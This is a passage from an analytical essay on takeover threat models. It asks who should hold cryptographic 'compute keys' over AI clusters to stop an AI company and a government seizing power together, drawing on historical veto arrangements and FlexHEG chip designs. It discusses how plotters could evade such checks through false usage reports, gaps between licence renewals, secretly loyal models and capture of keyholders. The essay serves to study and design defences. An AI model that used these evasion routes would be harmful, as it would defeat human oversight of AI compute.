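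Officials inside the executive were the first to check the programme effectively. John Yoo, a Justice Department lawyer, had written the early legal opinions without the knowledge of the head of his office. In 2003 the lawyers who took over, Jack Goldsmith and Patrick Philbin, found that the opinions misdescribed parts of the programme and left out a relevant section of the 1978 law. In March 2004 James Comey, acting as attorney general while John Ashcroft was seriously ill, refused to support reauthorising those parts of the programme.

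The White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, and the chief of staff took the document to Ashcroft's hospital room. Ashcroft told them that Comey was the attorney general now. The next morning Bush signed the authorisation without the Justice Department's approval, and Gonzales certified it in Ashcroft's place. They could do this because no law required the attorney general to certify it. Comey, Goldsmith and the director of the FBI, Robert Mueller, then prepared to resign. On 17 March, after Comey and Mueller had each told him their objections, Bush ended some of the disputed activities and changed others.

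That took almost two and a half years from the first authorisation, and public exposure took more than four. The New York Times broke the story in December 2005, after holding it for about a year because the White House had asked it not to publish. Between July 2004 and January 2007 the government moved the programme in stages onto court orders.

#### Immunity

In July 2006 a federal judge allowed AT&T's customers to sue the company. Two years later Congress blocked such suits with a law that the Senate passed by 69 votes to 28. The Congressional Research Service's *Retroactive Immunity Provided by the FISA Amendments Act of 2008* explains that the attorney general could certify that a company qualified for immunity, and a court would dismiss the case if "substantial evidence" supported the certificate. In December 2011 an appeals court upheld the immunity in a ruling on 33 combined lawsuits,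 whose defendants included AT&T, Sprint Nextel, Verizon and BellSouth (Associated Press, 2011). Lawfare reported that the court let a suit against the government itself go ahead on the same day.

The 2008 law that gave the companies immunity also ordered the inspectors general's review of the programme. The immunity set a precedent, so a chief executive now has less to fear from helping a president who can offer a legal opinion and point to a national emergency. Supporters of immunity could say that the companies had relied on the government's word. Gonzales told the inspectors general that the attorney general's approval had mattered partly because the cooperating companies needed to know of it.

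Much of the classified review became public only in 2015, after The New York Times sued for it. The Justice Department's watchdog office, DOJ OIG, announced a further release, also after litigation by the newspaper.

Supporters of domestic checks can fairly say that Americans brought the programme under court supervision without foreign help. The programme was not an attempt to seize power, and the NSA's inspector general found no evidence of intentional misuse. Officials who believed they were preventing terrorist attacks had reason to back down when the Justice Department told them they were breaking the law, but people planning to seize power together would not have that reason.

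### State capture in South Africa, 2009–2018

South Africa's case comes closer to a joint seizure of power, because the private partner helped choose the officials who should have restrained it. Jacob Zuma became president in May 2009. The brothers Ajay, Atul and Rajesh Gupta owned computer, mining and media businesses, and one of Zuma's sons was their business partner. A judicial commission led by Raymond Zondo later found that the family had influenced the appointment of ministers and the heads of state companies, and profited from those companies' contracts. South Africans call this "state capture". Zuma and the Guptas have denied wrongdoing.

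Three intelligence chiefs told the commission that in 2011 they had wanted to investigate the family and their minister had opposed it. All three soon left their posts. Little more happened until 9 December 2015, when Zuma dismissed the finance minister, Nhlanhla Nene, and appointed a little-known member of parliament. The currency fell sharply, bankers and senior figures in the ruling African National Congress (ANC) objected, and within four days Zuma had replaced the new minister with Pravin Gordhan, who had held the job before.

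The following March the deputy finance minister, Mcebisi Jonas, said publicly that the Guptas had offered him Nene's job before Zuma dismissed Nene. Several institutions then acted within the same year:

- On 31 March 2016 the Constitutional Court ruled, in a case about public money spent on Zuma's private home, that the president had to comply with the remedies ordered by the Public Protector, the national ombudsman.
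- The four largest banks closed the accounts of Gupta companies. They kept them closed although a group of ministers took up the family's complaint.
- The Public Protector, Thuli Madonsela, investigated the family's influence and instructed Zuma to set up a commission of inquiry. Because Zuma was himself implicated, the chief justice was to choose the judge.

Madonsela finished the report on 14 October 2016, at the very end of a seven-year term. Zuma went to court to delay its publication but withdrew, and the report came out on 2 November. If the investigation had needed a few more weeks, it would have passed to Madonsela's successor, Busisiwe Mkhwebane, a much less effective ombudsman. Parliament removed Mkhwebane for misconduct in 2023, after courts had overturned several of Mkhwebane's reports. A compute key held by the same office would also have passed to Mkhwebane when Madonsela's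 term ended.

None of this removed Zuma, who dismissed Gordhan in March 2017. That May, journalists began publishing stories based on a huge cache of the Guptas' emails, which whistleblowers had copied. The emails showed in detail how the family dealt with ministers and state companies. In August, parliament voted on a motion of no confidence by secret ballot, so that ANC members could vote against Zuma without being identified. Some did, but the motion failed by 198 votes to 177.

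The ruling party finally acted when its leadership changed. In December 2017 a court ordered Zuma to appoint the commission within 30 days, and a few days later Cyril Ramaphosa narrowly beat Zuma's preferred candidate for the ANC presidency. The party told Zuma to resign, and he did so on 14 February 2018, the day before parliament was due to vote on another no-confidence motion.

The resignation came 26 months after Nene's dismissal and more than six years after the intelligence chiefs' first concerns. No foreign government had a veto, and none was needed. The United States sanctioned the Guptas only in October 2019. Foreigners still had informal influence. Investors' reaction to Nene's dismissal frightened the ANC, and the banks worried about breaching foreign anti-corruption laws as well as South Africa's. On the other side, a British public relations firm, Bell Pottinger, ran a campaign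 for the Guptas that inflamed racial tensions.

The South African case offers stronger support for relying on domestic checks than the American one, because several institutions defied a sitting president and eventually prevailed. However, Zuma never controlled enough of the ANC, the courts or the press to stop them. The Guptas wanted contracts that paid out over years, so they had no use for a sudden takeover, and they had no machines that could have carried one out.

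### If a grab takes days instead of years

The main objection to relying on domestic checks is that they were slow in both countries, and AI could make a power grab fast. Forethought expects advanced systems to do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. If everything sped up that much, the 26 months between Nene's dismissal and Zuma's resignation would shrink to between two days and four weeks. That is an upper bound on the speedup, because thinking is only part of a power grab. Factories still take time to build drones, and an army takes time to adopt them. But two partners could plan in secret and leave only the last few days visible.

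Institutions that are too slow to check the executive could use AI to keep up. Forethought recommends that opposition parties, auditors and courts have access to AI as good at planning and legal analysis as whatever the executive uses. A court could then draft a ruling within hours, but it would still need judges willing to sign it and officials willing to carry it out.

AI could also remove the people who made the collusion visible. In the United States, Bush changed course when senior officials were about to resign. In South Africa, a deputy minister described a job offer and whistleblowers copied a server's worth of email. A company whose AI systems do its research has few employees who can leak, and a department run by AI systems can keep working when its head resigns. Forethought wants employees to keep their influence even after AI could replace them, and Davidson urges them to decide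 in advance what would make them speak out. Neither proposal helps much once the company's leaders have dismissed most of the staff.

Supporters can reply that if a statute required a weekly account of what every large cluster is running, opposition legislators would get it without relying on a leak from inside the company. Compute keys could strengthen this requirement, though Forethought's plan does not combine the two. Chips could need an operating licence that the legislature and the court would renew only after receiving the account and hearing from auditors they had chosen themselves. If the report were missing, the machines would stop, so the partners could no longer gain time by stalling, as the White House did when it told legislators too little for them to object.

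The people running a cluster could still send a false report about its use. Auditors can compare reported jobs with the electricity and compute the cluster uses, but a job's stated purpose is much harder to check. Davidson suggested on the AXRP podcast that companies could deposit a copy of each model with a secure third party. A digital fingerprint would show whether the deposited copy matched the one in use, and testers could look for secret loyalties again years later, with better tools. A company might hesitate to plant a loyalty if it could never erase the evidence. But if the power grab succeeded first, its leaders would decide whether anyone ran those tests.

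Disclosure also has to become routine before the partners have anything to hide. Forethought says the safeguards it proposes must be in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup. In August 2026, American senators were still writing to the White House to find out what was in its rules for testing frontier models.

Even a fully informed legislature would need to keep its key long enough to refuse. In South Africa, the banks, the ombudsman and the judges could defy Zuma because nobody sent soldiers to their offices. If a company and its government seized power together over a few days, police or robots that obeyed the executive could take the opposition's key the day after it learned what the cluster was doing.

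## The view that foreign governments must hold keys

Police who obey the president can seize a key kept in the host state's own parliament or supreme court, but not one kept in London, Tokyo or Delhi. The executive also cannot dismiss the foreign officials who look after a key or serve emergency orders on them. Foreign governments have their own intelligence services, so they can check the stated purpose of a computing job without relying on the executive's briefing.

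Foreign governments also have a strong reason to refuse. Forethought warns that very rapid AI progress could make one country dominant over all the others, so whoever seized power there could end up controlling the rest of the world. A French or Indian government that signed for a joint power grab in Washington might give up its own country's independence.

A public refusal by several allied governments might help even if the executive found a way around it, because soldiers would hear someone contradict the plotters. But it could backfire, because a president could call it foreign interference and rally people against it.

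Forethought suggests that countries could share decisions about AI through agreements like the Quebec Agreement, a wartime pact that gave Britain a veto over American use of atomic bombs. Forethought does not discuss foreign governments holding keys to compute, so the argument for such keys extends its premises. The Quebec Agreement is probably their closest precedent, and it lasted less than five years.

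### The Quebec Agreement, 1943–1948

President Franklin Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) in secret on 19 August. Each country had been working on a bomb, but Britain could not afford to build the huge plants during the war. The agreement pooled the two efforts, with the United States expected to bear most of the cost. In return, Churchill let the American president set the terms on which Britain could profit from atomic energy after the war. The two governments promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it "against third parties without each other's consent". A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would supervise the work from Washington and settle disputes about what the agreement meant.

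The British veto was only a promise. Americans assembled the bombs and flew the planes that carried them, and the bombs had no lock that required British participation to open. Congress did not know the agreement existed.

#### How Britain consented

In April 1945 Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson, a British member of the Combined Policy Committee, told London that the Americans would soon need an answer about using the atomic bomb on Japan. *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans 2009) shows that little discussion followed. Churchill and Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, mainly considered what form the consent should take. Churchill initialled the text on 1 July. Three days later Wilson told the committee that the British government concurred, and the minutes record no conditions (Combined Policy Committee 1945). The consent covered Hiroshima, Nagasaki and any further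 Japanese targets the Americans might choose.

Churchill's three main advisers on the bomb all had doubts about using it this way. Anderson was deeply concerned. Lord Halifax, the ambassador in Washington, raised the idea of giving Japan 48 hours' warning with the US Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, on his own initiative. Lord Cherwell, the prime minister's science adviser, assumed that the Americans would propose a plan to prevent an arms race before they used the bomb.

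Few other people in the British government knew enough to object. Churchill repeatedly refused to fully inform the Cabinet and the chiefs of staff, and wrote "What can they do about it?" beside one of Anderson's requests. Clement Attlee, who became prime minister shortly before the bombings, later said he had known "absolutely nothing" about the weapon.

Historians disagree about why Churchill agreed so readily. The official historians, John Ehrman and Margaret Gowing, thought the British knew they were too weak to do anything but approve the decision, and hoped that being helpful would keep the partnership going after the war. Others emphasise that Churchill wanted the bomb as a threat against the Soviet Union. Hymans attributes Churchill's agreement to his wish for a close union with the United States and his poor grasp of how much the bomb would change. Whichever is right, Churchill held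 the veto and expected to gain from saying yes. Britain never refused, so nobody knows whether the Americans would have respected a refusal.

#### How the veto ended

A second secret document, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), promised that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". "Tube alloys" was the British code name for the bomb project. The American copy was missing for years because someone, apparently taking the name literally, had filed the document with papers on naval equipment.

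In November 1945 Attlee, President Harry Truman and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". Their officials drafted a replacement for the Quebec Agreement that required only consultation before anyone used the bomb, but the governments never concluded it. Attlee then asked for help with Britain's own atomic programme. Truman answered that the memorandum's call for cooperation covered only basic science and did not oblige the United States to help build a plutonium reactor, according to Arneson's internal State Department history, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. In August 1946 Truman signed the McMahon Act, which ended most technical cooperation.

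The veto outlived this cooperation by more than a year. Congress's atomic energy committee learned of it in May 1947, and several members were outraged. That November the defence secretary, James Forrestal, met two of them, Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, and Robert Lovett of the State Department. Forrestal's *Memorandum of Conversation* records Lovett's explanation that Britain had wanted the veto partly because it feared reprisals if the Americans used atomic bombs in Europe. The State Department now intended to end the veto. Vandenberg said that if the department failed, he would propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain, which badly needed American money.

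Britain still had uranium that the Americans wanted. The two countries had split new ore equally since July 1946, and Britain had stockpiled about 3,200 tons, far more than it could use, while the American programme was running short. The British negotiators arrived in Washington under orders to give up none of it, but they agreed to run the stockpile down to a small fraction of its size and to let the United States have the Belgian Congo's entire output for two years.

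The new arrangement, dated 7 January 1948, also ended the rule on consent. It was written as the minutes of a committee meeting, so the Senate did not have to approve it. In *Statement by the Under Secretary of State*, Lovett (1948) told Congress's atomic energy committee that all "embarrassing political provisions" had gone and that the remaining exchange of information was "heavily loaded in our favor".

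Britain tried to recover some influence during the Korean War. In December 1950 Truman told Attlee that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain, but declined to put the promise in writing. Jessup (1950), in *Memorandum for the Record*, recorded the exchange in a single copy for the secretary of state's office. American officials then argued for removing the promise from the British minutes as well, because Truman had since corrected it. The British kept it in their own files but removed it from the copy they gave the Americans. The published communiqué said only that Truman wished to keep Attlee informed.

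#### A veto the stronger country no longer needs

The United States bargained away the British veto once Britain needed American help more than the Americans needed Britain. It did not have to defy a British refusal or openly break the rule on consent. A host state could remove foreign compute keys in the same way, openly and lawfully, years before anyone planned to seize power. Its leaders might have good motives, such as not wanting foreigners to delay its defence work, but foreign governments would no longer hold keys if a later president tried to seize power.

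Keys built into chips would be harder to discard than a clause in a secret agreement, because the host state would have to modify or replace the chips. But companies replace AI chips every few years anyway, so a government that wanted to remove foreign keys could order the next generation without them.

Much of the pressure on Britain came from American senators. Opposition legislators are among the most promising domestic keyholders, but they might also be the first to demand that foreign holders give up their keys. Designers who want both domestic and foreign keyholders should therefore expect the legislature to work against the foreign ones when nobody seems to be planning a power grab.

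### Thor missiles in Britain, 1958–1963

A later Anglo-American arrangement gave the outside holder much more physical control. Under a 1958 agreement, Britain took 60 American Thor missiles. Royal Air Force crews operated them at 20 stations, but the United States kept ownership and custody of the nuclear warheads. Launching a missile required a British officer's key to start the launch and an American officer's key to arm the warhead.

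If Britain is treated as the host state, the United States was the outside holder, and an American officer held its key a short distance from the missile. To fire alone, the British government would have had to overpower American personnel and then work out how to arm a warhead it did not own. The arrangement also kept the Americans from launching the missiles without British help. Under the Quebec Agreement, by contrast, Britain had no one who could physically stop the use of an American bomb.

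The United States was also the stronger partner and the supplier. Britain accepted a foreign officer with a veto because it got missiles it lacked, and seizing the warheads would have put the whole alliance at risk. The arrangement ended in 1963, after the Americans said they would stop supporting the missiles and as longer-range ones based in the United States came into service. So this arrangement, too, lasted as long as the stronger country needed it, even though the weaker country was the host.

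The equivalent for AI would be foreign officers stationed inside American data centres, each holding a key needed to run the cluster, or foreign ownership of some essential part. An American president seems very unlikely to agree to this without getting something in return. The most likely incentive is a steady supply of chips, since the United States cannot yet make enough of them without its allies.

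### Levers that foreign governments already have

A foreign government with no compute key can still put pressure on an American AI company and the White House by withholding equipment or chips, shutting data centres on its own soil, or closing its market. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in making AI chips each depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods covered by nuclear export rules has 6 to 59 manufacturers. American firms design most of the chips and run most of the cloud services, but making the chips depends on ASML in the Netherlands, TSMC in Taiwan, and companies in Japan and South Korea.

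The speeds in this table are rough judgments based on how each lever works.

| Lever | How soon it hurts | Does it stop machines already in the host state? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing chip-making equipment | Months for servicing and spare parts, years for new machines | No |
| Refusing to make or ship chips | Weeks to months | No |
| Closing data centres on foreign soil | Hours | No, only the ones abroad |
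| Restricting access to a market | Weeks to years | No |
| Refusing to sign with a compute key | At once for new jobs; when the operating licence expires for running ones | Yes, if the chips still obey the key |

The first two levers slow the growth of a country's stock of AI chips. Suppose that stock would otherwise double every year, and the country's suppliers cut it off completely. After six months it would have about 71% of the chips it would have had, and after a year it would have half. The cutoff would matter a lot in a long contest but would hardly affect a joint power grab that took a few weeks. The suppliers would also suffer. Taiwan relies on American support against China, and ASML's machines contain American parts, so Washington could retaliate in kind.

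Closing a data centre is the fastest of these levers, because a government can send its own police to switch off the power. Here foreign governments have the physical control that the Americans had over the Thor warheads, but most of the machines are outside their territory. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. In October 2025 the United States had computing power equivalent to 1,079,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, which was almost 14 times as much as the other six G7 members combined. Countries with cheap electricity could attract more American data centres and gain leverage, though a company planning to help a president seize power would presumably keep its most important computing jobs at home.

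Access to Europe's market is worth a great deal to AI companies. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. These powers could do some good early on, because the Commission does not answer to the White House and might find signs of a secret loyalty in a model before the company had sold it to an army.

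They would be much less effective once a power grab was under way. A company with $100 billion in turnover would risk a fine of at most $3 billion, which is small compared with the value of sharing control of a country. The Commission can keep a model out of Europe, but the president's staff could still use it in Washington. If the company never offered the model to Europeans, the Commission might not be able to examine it.

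These levers may be most useful in advance, for getting compute keys built. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, in which the countries that make advanced chips would require security features in them, possibly including operating licences and multiparty control. It aims to keep chips away from smugglers and from countries that refuse safety rules, and the United States would help enforce it as a member. The Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan could in principle demand the same features in chips for American data centres and hold some of the keys themselves. That goes well beyond Belfield's proposal and would take unity and nerve that these governments have rarely shown towards Washington.

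### Which governments would refuse

A scheme could rely on some foreign governments much more than others. In the table below, close allies are countries such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, which depend on the United States for part of their defence. Middle powers are countries such as India, Brazil and Switzerland, which have some independent power and no American defence guarantee. China is the obvious rival. The ratings are judgments about a joint seizure of power by an American AI company and the US government, and are not based on data.

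| Holder | Willingness to refuse a grab | Exposure to American pressure | Temptation to abuse the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close ally | Uncertain, because refusing could end the alliance | High | Low, mostly commercial |
| Middle power | Moderate, and higher if it fears American dominance | Moderate, through trade and access to AI | Moderate, to bargain for chips or models |
| Rival | High, unless the plotters offer it a deal | Low | Very high |

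The most acceptable holders are therefore the easiest to pressure. An American president could threaten to withdraw troops, stop sharing intelligence or impose tariffs. Britain gave up its veto in 1948 to a friendly American government that wanted only to act without British consent and to get more uranium. A government in the middle of seizing power would probably press much harder. Allied intelligence services are also less independent than they look, because they get some of their best information from American agencies.

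A rival such as China would not give in so easily, but nobody could treat its refusal as evidence of a coup, because it would also have reason to block American jobs that improved air defence or simply made the economy more productive. Belfield considers a joint AI project between the United States and China neither feasible nor desirable, because frontier AI has such large military and strategic uses that adversaries would struggle to cooperate on it, and because the risk of espionage is very high. A Chinese keyholder would pose a smaller espionage risk, since it would still have to see enough of each job to judge it. China might also trade its signature for concessions. For example, a president who needed one more key could promise not to oppose Chinese action against Taiwan.

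Middle powers look like a reasonable compromise, though it is unclear why Congress would accept India or Brazil as a keyholder when it would not accept Britain. A country that seems a reliable democracy when it receives a key might also have an authoritarian government ten years later.

#### Allies who gain from the grab

A key holder could be persuaded to sign by rewards as well as by threats. The company and the executive could offer a friendly government early access to the best models, a defence guarantee or a share of the profits. The White House was reportedly already choosing who could use new American models in 2026. An allied leader might also sign because they wanted a particular president to stay in power. Or they might sign in exchange for help keeping power at home, with the American company supplying AI systems loyal to them.

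The damage one willing ally can do depends on how many foreign signatures the scheme requires. Suppose the plotters control every domestic key, and three foreign governments hold one key each. Each government has a 20% chance of signing for the plotters, independently of the others. If the plotters need one foreign signature, they have about a 49% chance of getting it. The chance falls to about 10% if they need two, and to under 1% if they need all three.

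If two of the three governments must agree and one ally already has, the plotters need only one of the other two, and their chance rises from 10% to 36%. If instead one of the three is a rival that always refuses, they need both of the others, and their chance falls to 4%. But the rival would refuse lawful jobs too, so either of the other two governments could in effect veto anything the host state wanted to run. Three close allies would also be less independent than this calculation assumes, because a single threat to leave an alliance would put pressure on all of them.

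Dividing each foreign key within its own country would force a president to win over several institutions there. Churchill could give Britain's consent almost alone because he controlled who knew about the bomb. A scheme could instead require a foreign government to have its own experts read the job description, and then to get the agreement of a senior judge or a parliamentary committee that included the opposition, before it signed. This would slow ordinary approvals. It would also spread secrets more widely, which would give the host state another reason to refuse the scheme.

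### Sharing an AI project with allies

Foreign governments could also be partners in developing the AI. Belfield proposes a partnership led by the United States, with allied governments and the main AI and chip companies sharing the cost of very large clusters. Belfield bases this on the F-35 fighter, which several countries helped pay for and got different levels of access to. Belfield ranks the partnership against purely private and purely national projects, placing it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility.

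Allies would not have a veto. Belfield considers deciding by consensus, by majority, or by votes weighted by contribution, and concludes that each risks either gridlock or the United States being outvoted. More likely, the United States would decide after consulting its allies. They could object, and could leave if nobody listened, options that the economist Albert Hirschman called voice and exit. The clusters would be in the United States, and the American national security community would guard them.

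The allies' ability to leave the project might be enough in an ordinary disagreement. Belfield expects that the Americans would make better decisions if they had to explain them to partners who could walk away, and that a joint project would find it harder to hide the start of a major training run. Both points also apply to a joint power grab, because the plotters would have to deceive foreign staff and officials from the start. But withdrawing in protest would not stop the plotters, because the chips the allies had helped to pay for would stay in buildings guarded by the American executive. Some allies might also stay silent to keep their access to the project's AI.

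Belfield cites the Manhattan Project as an example of what to avoid, and writes that it gave allies no part in decisions. In fact, the Quebec Agreement gave Britain a formal veto, though Churchill's blanket consent meant that it made little difference in practice. Under Belfield's proposal, allies would not have even a formal veto, but they would know far more about the project than the British Cabinet knew about the bomb in 1945, and several parliaments would debate it in public.

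The allies' bargaining power depends on whether they could manage without the United States. Belfield thinks they might have a credible alternative, though "very much a second-best", in a joint project with Dutch and East Asian chip-making, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. They could slow an American project by withholding these from it. The alternative is weakest on defence, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for protection against China. Belfield doubts that they could replace that protection themselves or that Britain or France would extend their own nuclear protection to them.

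### Building frontier AI in other countries

Abecassis and colleagues, researchers at Oxford and elsewhere, treat an independent project as the best choice rather than a fallback. Their November 2025 blueprint is for "AI bridge powers", countries with good researchers and some computing capacity but too little money to stay at the frontier alone. If these countries buy American or Chinese AI, the supplier can spy on them, restrict the service or cut it off, but if they go without it, their economies and armies fall behind. The researchers call these outcomes dependency and weakness, and recommend that the countries build frontier models together to avoid both.

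The plan relies on pooling what they already have:

- The EU expects five "gigafactories" with over 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If all of them open on time, they will have at least 500,000 chips, a little under half of what the United States had in October 2025 measured in H100s. The comparison is rough because newer chips are faster, and the American total is growing too.
- Of the 100 most cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Many of them live in the United States, and the blueprint hopes that good salaries and a project they believe in would bring them home.
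- The members would share the cost of cleaning and labelling data, which is expensive and which American companies each pay for separately.

The blueprint projects that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of a leading cluster from $3 billion to almost $21 billion, but it describes these figures as unreliable. It also says the partnership could not match American spending at first and would have to rely on better methods and a narrower focus.

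A second source of frontier AI, such as a good European model, could make a joint power grab inside the United States harder to complete and much harder to extend abroad. It would not stop the grab, because the president's drones would work just as well. But foreign governments would have comparable AI for defending their computers, and could lend it to American judges or opposition legislators who had lost access to the company's best systems. Forethought lists supporting frontier AI and chip production in several countries as a way to spread decision-making internationally without a formal agreement. It also recommends sharing AI that is good at strategy with trusted foreign governments when making it public would be too dangerous.

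Independent AI would also make foreign governments better keyholders. An American threat to cut off access to AI would worry them less, and their experts would be better able to understand the jobs they were asked to sign. But the partnership's members could be tempted to use their keys to American compute to hold back a competitor.

A partnership of this kind would still run mostly on chips sold by American companies, as the blueprint acknowledges. An American executive could stop further sales, but the chips already in Europe would keep running, just as those already in America would keep running under a Dutch or Taiwanese embargo. This would change if the chips needed an operating licence that Washington helped to renew. The keys that let foreign governments refuse an American job could then also let the people behind a power grab switch off the clusters of countries trying to resist them.

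## The view that an international body must hold keys

An American president would have to win over only one prime minister to get Britain's signature, but a council of governments if an international body held the key. The council's staff would already have checked the computing job against published rules. Such a body should be harder to buy off than a single ally. It should also have less reason than a rival such as China to refuse lawful American work, because most of its members would gain nothing from harming the American economy.

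Suppose nine governments sit on the council, not counting the host state, and five must sign to approve a job. If each independently has a 20% chance of signing for the people behind a power grab, the chance that at least five sign is about 2%. A single allied government holding the key alone would sign 20% of the time. But if there is also a 15% chance that one threat sways all nine governments at once, the council's chance of approving the job rises to about 17%, which is hardly better than the single ally's. The case for an international body therefore depends on whether a powerful host state can pressure all its members at once.

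The most detailed designs for such a body come from FlexHEG, a research programme on building shared rules into AI chips. It focuses mainly on rivalry between states, so any claim about how well its designs would work against a company and its own government is an inference.

### Designs in which several governments sign

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, which would accept new rules only if enough authorised parties had signed them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a basic version in which those parties are a few major states or blocs, called approvers. Smaller states could share one approver's position. A new set of rules needs every approver's signature and lasts for a limited time, such as three months.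 If the approvers cannot agree on the next set, a majority can extend the current one. Without an extension, the chips lock or fall back to baseline rules that allow little more than small clusters and previously approved workloads.

These approvers vote on rules and never see individual jobs, and Aarne and Petrie concede that a chip cannot detect malicious use by itself. A president's staff who used an approved model to track opponents would probably not break any rule, and the host state could veto any new rule against this.

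Refusing an operating licence could stop a particular cluster. To prevent abuse, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so chips would stop only if all those states refused. That would protect a country from hostile neighbours, but in a joint power grab the host state would license the cluster itself. A stricter scheme would require licences from a majority of the states, or from all of them.

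| Design | Who must sign | If the holders are silent or deadlocked | Effect on a joint power grab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared rules | Every approver for new rules, a majority to extend old ones | The rules lapse, and chips lock or run only baseline jobs | Little, if the current rules allow the job |
| Licence from any one state | One major state | Chips stop only if every state withholds its signature | None, because the host state signs |
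| Licence from a majority | More than half of the states | Chips stop when the licence expires | The host state needs many partners |
| Licence from all | Every state | Chips stop when the licence expires | One refusal is enough, for lawful jobs too |
| Verification only | Nobody | Chips keep running | Other governments may get a warning |

The length of the licence matters as much as the number of signatures. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that the operator of a chip with a three-month licence can ignore a new rule for up to three months. Plotters who began the day after a renewal would have almost three months before a refusal to renew stopped them. Weekly licences would cut this to seven days, but a council of governments would have to agree 52 times a year, and a single missed vote could halt every large cluster.

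Exemptions would open another gap. Aarne and Petrie suggest that vetoes might cover only chips used for AI research, while chips that run finished models follow baseline rules. This would prevent a deadlock from shutting down hospitals, but it would also let a president keep using a model the company had already trained.

### A secretariat that checks but holds no key

A treaty could instead create a secretariat that verifies how countries use their chips. In the version Aarne and Petrie describe, an international body would set the standard for secure chips, oversee their production, and keep a register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres. National intelligence agencies would search for secret sites and report them to the body, much as they do with nuclear programmes. Member states would agree on the norms and decide how to punish violations.

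Data centre operators would prove to outsiders that they were following the norms, but if they refused, their chips would keep running. An executive seizing power could order them to stop reporting, though that would alert other governments, and the legislature too if the treaty required the secretariat to inform it. Aarne and Petrie doubted in 2025 that a country could gain a decisive advantage within hours of breaking the rules, so there might be time to respond, but governments abroad would mostly be limited to export bans and other slow measures.

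A secretariat with inspectors would also need its own key to block a job. Its staff could review each job, its council could vote on it, and officials in several countries could each hold part of the signing key. This arrangement goes beyond Aarne and Petrie's proposal, which gives the keys to governments.

#### Why a country would stay in

Aarne and Petrie use a simple game between two states to work out when a state would keep to such an agreement. Staying in is worth 1 to each state, winning an AI race is worth *W*, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. Let *p* be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *q* the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe. Breaking the agreement is worth *W*(1 − *p*)*q*, so a state does better to stay in if this is below 1. If *W* is 1.5 and *p* is 10%, a state does better to stay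 in unless *q* is above about 74%.

The value of *W* seems plausible for a country but much too low for a president who expects to lose the next election and could instead rule indefinitely. If winning were worth five times as much to that president as staying in the agreement, the agreement would hold only while the chance of winning was below about 22%. An agreement would therefore be harder to sustain against a joint power grab than under the rivalry the model describes.

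### Whether the host state could capture the body

A veto would help the plotters if the council had to vote to stop a cluster, because the host state could block the vote. The United States can veto almost any decision at the UN Security Council. If the council instead had to vote to let a cluster run, an American veto could only stop other countries' computing jobs. A scheme meant to survive a joint power grab therefore needs chips that stop when the council fails to agree.

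The power to stop other countries' computing jobs is still dangerous. Aarne and Petrie worry that a state could get around the controls on its own chips and then disable everyone else's by refusing to sign for them. Letting a majority extend the current rules would remove this threat. But if a single state could extend them, it could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly sign an extension of the old ones for its own data centres. They also expect each major state to insist on a veto over rule changes, since the others might otherwise write rules against it.

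The United States was able to capture the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in 2002 through money and appointments. It accused the organisation's head, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, of mismanagement. Bustani said the United States was acting out of anger at his efforts to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have meant sending inspectors there. The United States threatened to withhold its contribution, which made up 22% of the budget. That April the member states voted 48 to 7 to dismiss Bustani, with 43 abstaining, although they had re-elected him unanimously two years earlier. An international tribunal ruled in 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him compensation, but by then he had a successor.

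A council that held a compute key could guard against this by dividing the key among officials whose terms end in different years, and by collecting several years' contributions in advance. Neither measure would help if most members were willing to vote as the host state wished.

### US sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for genocide, war crimes and other grave offences. The United States is not one of its 125 member states. In February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions over the court's investigation of American conduct in Afghanistan and its arrest warrants for Israeli leaders.

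By August 2026, the US administration had sanctioned 13 people at the International Criminal Court. It began with Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor at the time, then added four judges in June 2025, two more judges and both deputy prosecutors in August, and another two judges in December. In August 2026 it sanctioned the court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer, Abdoulaye Seye. The court called those sanctions a "flagrant attack" on its independence, according to *ICC says US sanctions 'flagrant attack' on court independence* (2026).

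On 9 October the United States sanctioned the whole International Criminal Court. Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to dismantle it "piece by piece", as Agence France-Presse reported in *The US hits the ICC with sweeping sanctions* (2026). American companies and individuals have until 7 April 2027 to end their dealings with the court.

#### Banking and software

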